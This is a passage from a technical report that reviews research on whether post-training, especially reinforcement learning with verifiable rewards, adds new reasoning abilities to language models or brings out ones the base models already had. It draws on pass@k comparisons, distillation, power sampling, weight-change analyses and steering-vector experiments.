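The definition also addresses part of Raghavendra and colleagues' objection. A model may need only a few hundred bytes to reach 72% and far more to reach 95%, so a score that keeps rising with more data is consistent with low complexity at a modest target. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) had earlier counted as superficial only what a model could do after researchers retrained its last layer, and reasoning tasks failed that test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found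 that retraining the last layer gives long programs and poor scores, and they see no reason to restrict "superficial" to that method.

Their comparison of training stages supports dividing the credit more evenly between pre-training and post-training. With random weights, the best program they found for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 1.1% on GSM8K. After pre-training, the best scored 67.6% but took about 5 million bits. With the post-trained model, going beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training thus greatly reduced the number of bits needed to reach an ability that pre-training had already made reachable.

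Post-training also raised the best GSM8K score of SmolLM3, a smaller model, from 58.4% to 82.8%. None of the programs tested reached 82.8% from the pre-trained weights. Part of this rise may have come from practice on similar problems, since both models' post-training data included GSM8K's training set.

The measure also omits the work of finding the program. It counts only the finished program's length, and a short program may take a long search. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) measures the learning process instead and, like *Bits That Count*, counts generalisable information. Each further example adds less of this information when training elicits an existing ability, but may add more for a while when training teaches a new one. So far the framework rests on proofs and toy models, and its value for disputes about large models depends on measurements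 that have not yet been made.

### Giving every model the same preparation

If a few hundred bytes can move a score by 40 points or more, a comparison between two models may mostly reflect which one had been trained for the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) found this effect between generations of base models. A developer trains on the test task by, for example, adding question-and-answer material to pre-training or choosing pre-training data according to benchmark results. The term doesn't cover cheating with leaked answers.

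They took 56 base models and fitted each one's accuracy A to

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the computing power used in pre-training, c is the point at which scores start to rise, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. This lead was 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K.

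Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models gained far more than the newer ones, and θ fell to a small value that the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

The newer models' lead also disappeared, without any training, when MMLU was scored by the probability a model assigned to each full answer rather than by the letter it picked. The newer models were better at multiple choice but did not necessarily know more.

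The finding makes it harder to credit gains to a particular stage of training. An untuned base model may score poorly only because it is unfamiliar with the test format, in which case comparing it with its tuned version gives post-training too much credit. Pre-training can also get too much credit, because a newer base model may score well after its developer moved practice with the format into pre-training, when fine-tuning could have had the same effect. Once models were equally prepared, pre-training compute explained most of the remaining differences between them. *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, 2026) likewise reports that a base model's perplexity predicts how well it will do after fine-tuning.

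However, equal preparation does not test elicitation alone. The mathematics set had about 200 million tokens, over 250 times as many as LIMA's, which is enough to teach a model something as well as familiarise it with a test.

### From chat to reasoning

Zhou and colleagues were largely right about chat behaviour. A good prompt or about a thousand examples could bring out the tone and form of an assistant's answers, and copying a better assistant's style did not give a model that assistant's knowledge. Their claim about capabilities in general was too strong, because accuracy on mathematics and multi-step questions kept improving with much more training.

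The experiments also had little bearing on the reasoning models that followed, because they mostly tested supervised fine-tuning on ready-made answers, not RLVR. Interconnects rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis partly because training base models with reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems raises their scores on a range of reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a change of style.

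Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave base and tuned models the same preparation before comparing them. They trained each model by reinforcement learning, first on one problem with a known answer, then on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often. Before this preparation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extensive mathematical training, trailed various tuned versions of itself by an average of 27 points. Afterwards the gap nearly vanished. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the outputs of the much stronger R1 and stayed ahead.

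Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. But they prepared the base model with reinforcement learning, so it had already received further training when it caught up with models trained by more elaborate methods. The experiment shows that many of these methods added little beyond a simple one, but not whether the simple one brought out an existing ability or created a new one.

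## Can a base model already solve what a reinforcement-trained model solves?

Researchers can test what a model could do before reinforcement learning by letting the base model try each problem hundreds of times. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on many pairs of base and reinforcement-trained models. They concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model find right answers more often, but that the base model could already reach nearly all of those answers. Much of the later research on the subject tries to confirm or refute this conclusion.

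### Hundreds of attempts per problem

In mathematics, Yue and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They compared each with a version that other researchers had trained with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. They also included two stronger reinforcement-trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K's school problems to the AIME, and each model had up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could generate up to 16,384 tokens. Outsiders don't know how much worked mathematics was in the Qwen base models' training data.

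The reinforcement-trained models were ahead with one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, the reinforcement-trained model started nearly 30 points ahead, but the base model eventually overtook it. Yue and colleagues found similar patterns in programming and in mathematics problems with images, although the starting models for programming had already had some post-training.

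They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, and tested it on those problems and on 821 others.

| GRPO steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
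| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Single-attempt accuracy rose throughout training, while coverage, the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts (pass@256), slowly fell. The fall was small at first. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model. There is therefore stronger evidence that reinforcement learning added little coverage than that it always reduces coverage.

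### Why the curves cross

Pass@1 depends on how often a model succeeds, and pass@k at a large k depends on how many problems it can solve at all, so training can raise one and lower the other. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 5% of its attempts. Reinforcement learning raises the rate to 90% on 80 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 20. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 72%, but the trained model can never solve more than 80 problems. The base model passes that total at 32 attempts per problem and eventually solves all 100. Yue and colleagues found this kind of change in Qwen2.5-7B on the Minerva benchmark. After training, more problems had success rates near 100%, fewer had rates of 10% or 20%, and more had a rate of zero.

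GRPO makes such a result likely because the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt in a group fails. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, all the attempts in a group of eight will fail 96% of the time. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the weights, and the model may lose its rare success on this one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues on these grounds that ordinary RLVR can exploit, preserve or destroy solutions the base model already samples, but needs some outside source of exploration to add new ones.

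The two curves would cross even if training taught the model to solve 10 new problems, provided it also lost the ability to solve 20 others. Yue and colleagues therefore compared the models problem by problem. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, with 1,024 attempts each, Qwen2.5-7B and its trained version both solved 19, the base model alone solved four, and the trained model alone solved none. On MATH500, with 128 attempts each, the trained model alone solved about five problems, but the base model solved all of them when given 1,024 attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. When it always chose its most probable token, the model got 29 GSM8K problems wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 sampled attempts.

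### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses, with repeats allowed, would include the right answer 64% of the time. A model's answers aren't spread so evenly, but a base model can still reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found at least one sound solution to five of six problems for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and to four of six for the trained model. The AIME sample was very small. Guessing is less of a concern in the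 programming results, since a program is very unlikely to pass all of its tests by luck.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used CoT-Pass@K, a version of pass@k that counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with the reinforcement-trained DAPO-Qwen-32B, and had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each chain of thought several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as before, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam came out after the base model's training data ended.

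The advantage was much less clear on MATH500 and on AMC23, an easier competition, and Wen and colleagues found no improvement on Minerva. They acknowledge that their judge makes mistakes, though they checked some of its verdicts by hand. Still, their result removes much of the support that the AIME curves gave to Yue and colleagues' conclusion.

Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that rewarding a model only for correct final answers tends to improve its reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 10%, and a model reasons soundly in 20% of its attempts. The average reward is 0.26, so on average sound attempts score 0.64 above it and unsound ones 0.16 below. Training will then favour sound reasoning even though no one checks the reasoning itself. But this only works if the model already produces some sound reasoning, so the proof is as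 consistent with training drawing out an existing ability as with training adding a new one.

### Low perplexity and a few decisive tokens

To support their claim that the reasoning was already in the base model, Yue and colleagues measured how well that model predicted the trained model's answers. They collected 16 answers from each model for two AIME problems and calculated each answer's perplexity under the base model. The trained model's answers had perplexities at the lower end of the range for the base model's own answers, and a larger check found that these perplexities decreased further as training went on. Yue and colleagues took this to mean that the base model was very likely to write such answers itself.

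That inference is doubtful, because perplexity is an average over tokens. If the base model gives 997 tokens of a 1,000-token answer a probability of 90% each, and the three decisive ones 1% each, the answer's perplexity is about 1.13. That is lower than the 1.25 it would have if every token had a probability of 80%. Yet the base model would produce all three decisive tokens only once in a million attempts. An answer can also get a lower perplexity by repeating parts of the question, since copied words are easy to predict.

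In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the gain from reinforcement learning depends on a few tokens. Training had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They ran the base and trained models side by side and used the trained model's choice wherever the models' most probable next tokens differed. They sampled every other token from the base model. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but the score rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

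One of those tokens was the opening word, and making the base model start with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues kept this opening but used the base model's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed, the score was only 14.7%, so most of the later gain came from the trained model's tokens at those points. The base model could do nearly all of the reasoning, but at a few important points it tended to produce a different token from the trained model.

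### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained to imitate R1's solutions. Its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k tested. Imitating R1's solutions can teach the smaller model reasoning that it might never produce by itself.

The contrast persists when both methods use the same starting model and the same problems. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by supervised fine-tuning and another with DAPO, a relative of GRPO. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the DAPO copy solved 40.8% of the problems and the fine-tuned copy 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the DAPO copy solved 55.2% and the fine-tuned copy 66.9%. The fine-tuned copy's coverage matched or exceeded the base model's on all six benchmarks, while the DAPO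 copy lost coverage on four.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right about reinforcement learning, the limit they describe doesn't apply to all post-training. Distillation can raise it, although the new reasoning has to come from another model, which got it from its own training.

### Longer reinforcement learning

Yue and colleagues mostly studied small models and fairly short training runs. In their 2025 ProRL work, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA suggested that earlier runs had stopped before the models could explore properly and had often covered only one subject. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, which they periodically replaced so that the model could keep changing. They reported that the trained model could solve some puzzles that the starting model failed at every k they tried.

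That starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from R1, so it wasn't a base model in this report's sense. Wu and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind ProRL, tested it again with up to 16,384 attempts per puzzle. They also made the format instructions clearer and accepted more ways of writing an answer. The starting model had often lost marks for formatting errors such as missing spaces between digits, while ProRL, which had trained on this kind of puzzle, usually used the expected format.

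ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts shown on three tasks: a pattern puzzle with rows of digits, a planning puzzle called boxnet, and colouring the points of a 20-point graph. The starting model still solved more of these puzzles as it got more attempts. Wu and colleagues suggest that it could often do the separate steps but rarely put them together. On a harder set of graph-colouring problems, ProRL solved 96% on the first attempt against 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt against 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% against 40%.

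Across 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Some of these differences could be chance, because a model that can solve a question only very rarely may still fail in thousands of attempts. But larger reinforcement-trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters also lost more questions than they gained. Longer training let the model solve some new questions, mainly outside mathematics, but the total number it solved still fell.

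### Gains hidden by losses

Several papers from 2026 argue that reinforcement training shrinks the range of problems a model can solve because of how developers choose the training problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems during training. The model learns to solve some problems that it couldn't solve in 256 attempts, but it stops solving others, and these losses increasingly cancel the gains. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks, while training on easier problems could lower it substantially. If this holds more widely, a falling pass@256 is poor evidence that a model has learned nothing new.

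*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 across Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The method finds problems near the limit of what a model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, then uses reinforcement learning to make the new reasoning reliable. But the teacher supplies outside information, so the method is partly distillation and doesn't show what a model can discover alone.

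*KARL* (2026) tests agents that search for information over many steps. After three rounds of training, the better of two attempts by the trained model scored higher than the best of sixteen by GLM 4.5 Air, the model it started from. Sixteen attempts are too few to rule out that GLM 4.5 Air would catch up with more, since the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed tens or hundreds. The clearest case of reinforcement learning expanding what a model can solve comes from a small controlled experiment in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). It made problems solvable within 16 attempts that the pre-trained model could practically never solve in 1,024.

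The broadest replication supports Yue and colleagues. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published reinforcement-trained models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the reasoning models they started from. Yang divided each gain in single-attempt accuracy into three parts: finishing more answers before the token limit, getting a larger share of finished answers right, and solving problems that the starting model had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. Yang calls the third part reach, and subtracts from it the starting model's score on problems that the trained model always got wrong.

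Reach accounted for at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. With limits of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from finishing within the limit. When given 64,000 tokens, the starting models closed most of that gap on their own. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. After further sampling and a reading of the answers, only five of these still counted as problems that only the trained model could solve. In most of the other cases, the starting model found a correct answer when it had more attempts.

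Yang's definition allows only eight attempts, which favors reinforcement learning and so makes the low figure more convincing. But all 20 models started from reasoning models that had already been through distillation or other post-training, so the results are weak evidence of how much reinforcement learning could add to a model straight out of pre-training.

### Sampling from a sharpened base model

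High coverage in 1,024 attempts has little practical use unless someone can pick out the right answer. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get one good answer from a base model without checking answers. They reasoned that if reinforcement learning only concentrates probability on answers the base model already favours, a sampling procedure should be able to do the same.

Let p(x) be the probability that the base model gives to a whole answer x. Karan and Du sample from the power distribution, which gives each answer the probability

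p(x)^α / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. They set α to 4, so an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Lowering the sampling temperature, a common way to make a model less random, has a different effect from sharpening whole answers because it sharpens each token separately. Suppose a model starts 40% of its answers with A, which has only one continuation, and 60% with B, which has three continuations that each make up 20% of all answers. With α = 2, which squares the probabilities, sharpening the first token favours B by 0.36 to 0.16, but sharpening whole answers favours A by 0.16 to 0.12, because the most probable single answer starts with A. In a reasoning problem, sharpening whole answers can therefore steer the model away from an opening that looks natural but has no especially likely continuation.

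Nobody can calculate Z, since it sums over every possible answer. Karan and Du avoid it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which dates from 1953 and uses only ratios of probabilities. The model first writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything from there, and accepts the new version x′ in place of the old version x with probability

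min{1, [p(x′)/p(x)]^α · q(x | x′)/q(x′ | x)}

Here q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current version is x, and the last ratio corrects for proposals that are more likely in one direction than the other. After ten attempted rewrites, the model adds another block, and the process repeats until the response is complete, without using the correct answer at any step.

Karan and Du compared it with GRPO training on mathematics problems. These are the single-attempt scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where HumanEval is a programming test and GPQA consists of hard science questions:

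| Test | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

Power sampling recovered 87% of GRPO's gain on MATH500 and did better than GRPO on HumanEval. It also kept the variety of the base model's answers, so its pass@k stayed above GRPO's for every k above 1. But lowering the temperature had already recovered 67% of the MATH500 gain, which suggests that much of GRPO's effect was to reduce the randomness of the default sampling settings. Karan and Du's largest win over GRPO, 73.2% to 13.4% on HumanEval, is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, had already been post-trained and GRPO lowered its score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

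The procedure shifts computation from training to use. For a typical MATH500 answer of 679 tokens, it generates 8.84 times as many tokens as normal sampling. With the block size fixed, this multiplier grows in proportion to the answer's length, so an answer of 6,500 tokens would need about 85 times as many. Later versions are faster. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that the original wastes computation by spreading its rewriting evenly across an answer, when only a few points involve a real choice, so they direct the rewriting to those points. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed.

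The results have been weaker on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared the original method with ordinary sampling at a low temperature. The method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MATH500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. On the AIME, it gave no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. A base model's most probable answers are often right on moderately hard problems, but on the hardest ones the right answer may have a low probability.

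### A ceiling for models with far more reinforcement learning

The sampling studies suggest that most problems small and medium-sized models solve after modest amounts of RLVR were already solvable before training within a few hundred or thousand attempts, with a minority of real exceptions. Sampling can't prove that a problem is beyond a model's ability, since a model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Popular benchmarks also leave little room to show newly solvable problems when the starting model, given enough attempts, already solves over 90% of them.

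Magistral-Medium was the closest to a leading model that Yue and colleagues tested. The French company Mistral had trained it from Mistral-Medium-3 using only reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem, it solved about seven more problems than Mistral-Medium-3 on the 2024 AIME and eight more on the 2025 AIME, each of which has 30 problems. The gap narrowed steadily as the number of attempts grew. The researchers couldn't test o1, because OpenAI hasn't released its base model, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero was too slow to run. They left open whether the pattern would continue if developers used as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

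If SemiAnalysis's estimates of computing power are roughly right, that question was no longer hypothetical by 2026. The tasks had also become longer. If each attempt were as long as the median software-engineering attempt in Microsoft's run, a single machine would need about 66 days to make 1,024 attempts at one task. On tasks that long, a base model could fail every attempt in any practical number of samples, whether it lacked a skill or was only unreliable.

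Long training can also build on itself, because each round of reinforcement learning starts from the model the previous round produced. A problem that the base model would solve once in a million attempts may become solvable once in a hundred after training on easier problems, and the model can then earn rewards for it. ProRL's results suggest that longer training doesn't guarantee this, since even its second version lost more problems than it gained. But ProRL used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and mostly short puzzles and exam questions, so it was a limited test of what the largest training runs can do.

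## What does reinforcement learning change inside a model?

Researchers can't always distinguish a missing skill from an unreliable one by sampling a model's outputs, so they have also compared the weights, next-token probabilities and internal activity of open models before and after training. Most of their measurements suggest that reinforcement learning changes a model much less than distillation does. But a small internal change can have a large effect on what a model can do, so these measurements don't show that reinforcement learning adds little ability.

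### The share of weights that change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, which they define to include preference training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. By this count, reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The other 14% of this 671-billion-parameter model is still about 94 billion weights. In the models that the researchers examined layer by layer, the changes were spread across nearly the whole network.

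They then retrained two models from the same starting points, updating only the weights that had changed in the first run. One retrained model scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 69.8% after full training. Every weight in both models ended within 0.0001 of its final value in the first run. Training therefore didn't need to update the other weights. But the researchers could identify which weights to update only after a full run, and freezing weights that would hardly have changed anyway is unlikely to alter the result.

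Training methods other than reinforcement learning can also leave most of a model's weights unchanged. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, about 90% of the weights stayed the same. Preference training on text unlike the model's own output changed more than 90% of them. The number of changed weights seems to depend largely on how closely the training text resembles what the model already writes.

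### Changes lost to rounding

Part of the apparent stability comes from how computers store weights. Developers usually keep a precise 32-bit copy for training and run the model on a copy rounded to a 16-bit format, bfloat16. The rounding hides any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before the rounded copy changes, but at a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one step moves it by about 0.000003.

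Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that each training step pushed about 99% of the weights, yet about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, found that each step in a 30-billion-parameter model changed about 0.6% of the weights in the rounded copy but over 99% of those in the precise copy. The share of rounded weights that changes over a whole run is larger, because small changes add up in the precise copy until they show in the rounded one.

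In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their reinforcement learning with 32-bit numbers throughout. The models performed just as well, but the weight updates were no longer sparse. A model can therefore make the same gain whether few or nearly all of its weights appear to change.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also criticised the fixed threshold of 0.00001, because a weight of 0.000002 could triple and still count as unchanged. Using a threshold that scales with the size of the weight, they found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT. The lowest figures for reinforcement learning came from the two versions of ProRL, whose unusually long training had changed more than 60% of the weights. Reinforcement learning therefore changes fewer weights than SFT, but in long runs it isn't confined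 to a small part of the network.

Zhu and colleagues don't think rounding is the whole explanation, because if training kept pushing a weight in one direction, the change would build up in the precise copy until it was large enough to survive rounding. They compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods. In the layer they examined, for any two runs, 55% to 60% of the weights that either run changed were changed by both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. They argue that the structure of the pre-trained model steers the updates towards particular weights. If so, earlier training influences which weights reinforcement learning changes, but that doesn't limit what the changes can achieve.

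### A large gain from thirteen numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small an update could be and still improve a model. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Fixed matrices spread the effect of these numbers across the network, so the update could change many weights while containing very little information. Training the 13 numbers with reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while training them with supervised fine-tuning raised it to only 83%.

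They say the difference arises because a model trained with SFT has to absorb whole worked solutions, including details that don't matter, whereas a model trained with reinforcement learning only has to absorb which attempts were right. With four attempts per problem, that is at most four bits per problem.

Twenty-six bytes can't hold a method for solving word problems, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed. This is better evidence of elicitation than a count of changed weights, but it doesn't show that everything else came from the next-token stages, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through post-training. The result also depends on the model and the size of the gain. On an average of six mathematics tests, training 196 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recovered 87% of the improvement from full training. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had more to gain, it recovered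 only 29%.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested how well the size of a weight change predicts forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. In a small image-recognition network, three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, while the change in the network's output probabilities on the new task explained 96%. Measuring changes in outputs may therefore be a better way to learn what training has done than measuring changes in weights.

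### Which tokens change

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared next-token probabilities in Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained by RLVR. At each position in the trained models' answers to AIME problems, the team gave the base model the same preceding text and measured how much its probabilities differed from the trained model's. The probabilities were almost identical at more than 98% of positions for the version trained with SimpleRL, and at more than 83% for the version trained with DAPO. SFT changed the probabilities at many more positions.

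At positions where the probabilities differed substantially, the trained model's most likely token was still among the base model's top three over 90% of the time for SimpleRL and over 80% for DAPO. RLVR mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the base model.

The team then had the base model write the answers but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two differed substantially. With SimpleRL, replacing an average of 38 tokens per answer, or 3.9%, raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's own level. With DAPO, replacing 280 tokens, or 7.8%, raised it from 8% to over 44%. In the reverse swap, the base model supplied 173 tokens in each of the DAPO model's answers, and accuracy fell from 45% to below 8.5%, even though most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable to a reader. These results agree with the earlier experiment on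 Qwen3-4B-Base, in which about 4% of tokens accounted for most of the gain.

The base model wasn't necessarily only a few words away from the trained model's ability. The trained model had to use the whole answer so far to determine where to intervene and what to write. Choosing among three likely tokens at 280 points can require up to about 440 bits of information, and the right choices differ from problem to problem. Some of those tokens surely affect only the style, but others determine which method the model tries next.

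### Reasoning skills and when to use them

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to separate a model's reasoning skills from its ability to select when to use them. They studied nine reasoning models, which they call "thinking models", and the base model behind each. Four were trained with reinforcement learning, four with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and one, QwQ-32B, with both.

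The researchers first sorted each thinking model's reasoning into categories. They recorded its internal activity as it answered questions on many subjects and averaged the activity over each sentence. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild complicated data from a few recurring patterns, to find patterns in these averages. They limited it to at most three patterns per sentence and kept between 5 and 15 patterns for each model. Another language model then named each pattern based on sentences that showed it strongly. The categories included "Problem Decomposition" and "Numeric Calculation Steps".

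They then trained a steering vector for each category, which is a direction added to the base model's internal activity to bring out one kind of reasoning. They gave the base model solutions written by the thinking model and found the points where its most likely next token differed from the thinking model's. The autoencoder assigned each of these points to a category c. At such a point, the method changes the base model's activity h to

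h + α(h, c) · v_c

where v_c is the category's vector and α is a strength set by another small network. Training adjusted the vectors and that small network to make the thinking model's token more likely, without changing the base model's weights.

The finished hybrid runs both models side by side. If they predict the same next token, the hybrid uses it. Otherwise, the autoencoder assigns the thinking model's activity to a category, and the base model generates the token with that category's vector added. With the reinforcement-trained models, the hybrid steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens.

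Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models the hybrid closed:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

For example, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1% on MATH500, its reinforcement-trained version scored 95.8%, and the hybrid scored 81.8%. The hybrid therefore closed 20.7 points of the 34.7-point gap, or about 60%. A negative percentage means steering made the base model worse, and one above 100% means the hybrid beat the thinking model. In the table, "other MATH" refers to 1,000 more problems from the collection that MATH500 comes from.

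| Thinking model | Post-training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Reinforcement learning | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% |
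| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

On average, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the reinforcement-trained models. The paper reports 11% for the distilled models, which matches the average for GSM8K and MATH500 alone. Including the third test lowers the average to about 8%.

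If steering could imitate any kind of training, it should have worked for the distilled models too, so the high recovery figures for the reinforcement-trained models don't simply reflect a powerful technique. The best comparison is between the two 32-billion-parameter models, which both started from Qwen2.5-32B and ended with similar scores. Steering recovered several times as much of the gap for the reinforcement-trained model as for the distilled one. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. This fits the sampling studies, where distillation made more problems solvable and reinforcement learning mostly didn't.

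The vectors and the choice of category both contributed. For two of the reinforcement-trained models, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Picking categories at random cut this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrids worse than the base models.

Recovery was below average for the larger models. On the two harder tests, the hybrids recovered only 49% to 60% of the gap for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter reinforcement-trained models, which had gained more than 20 points, so up to about half of those gains remain unexplained. The 107% figure came from a model that had gained less than 10 points. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that recovery may have been low for distilled models partly because the vectors failed to capture what those models had learned.

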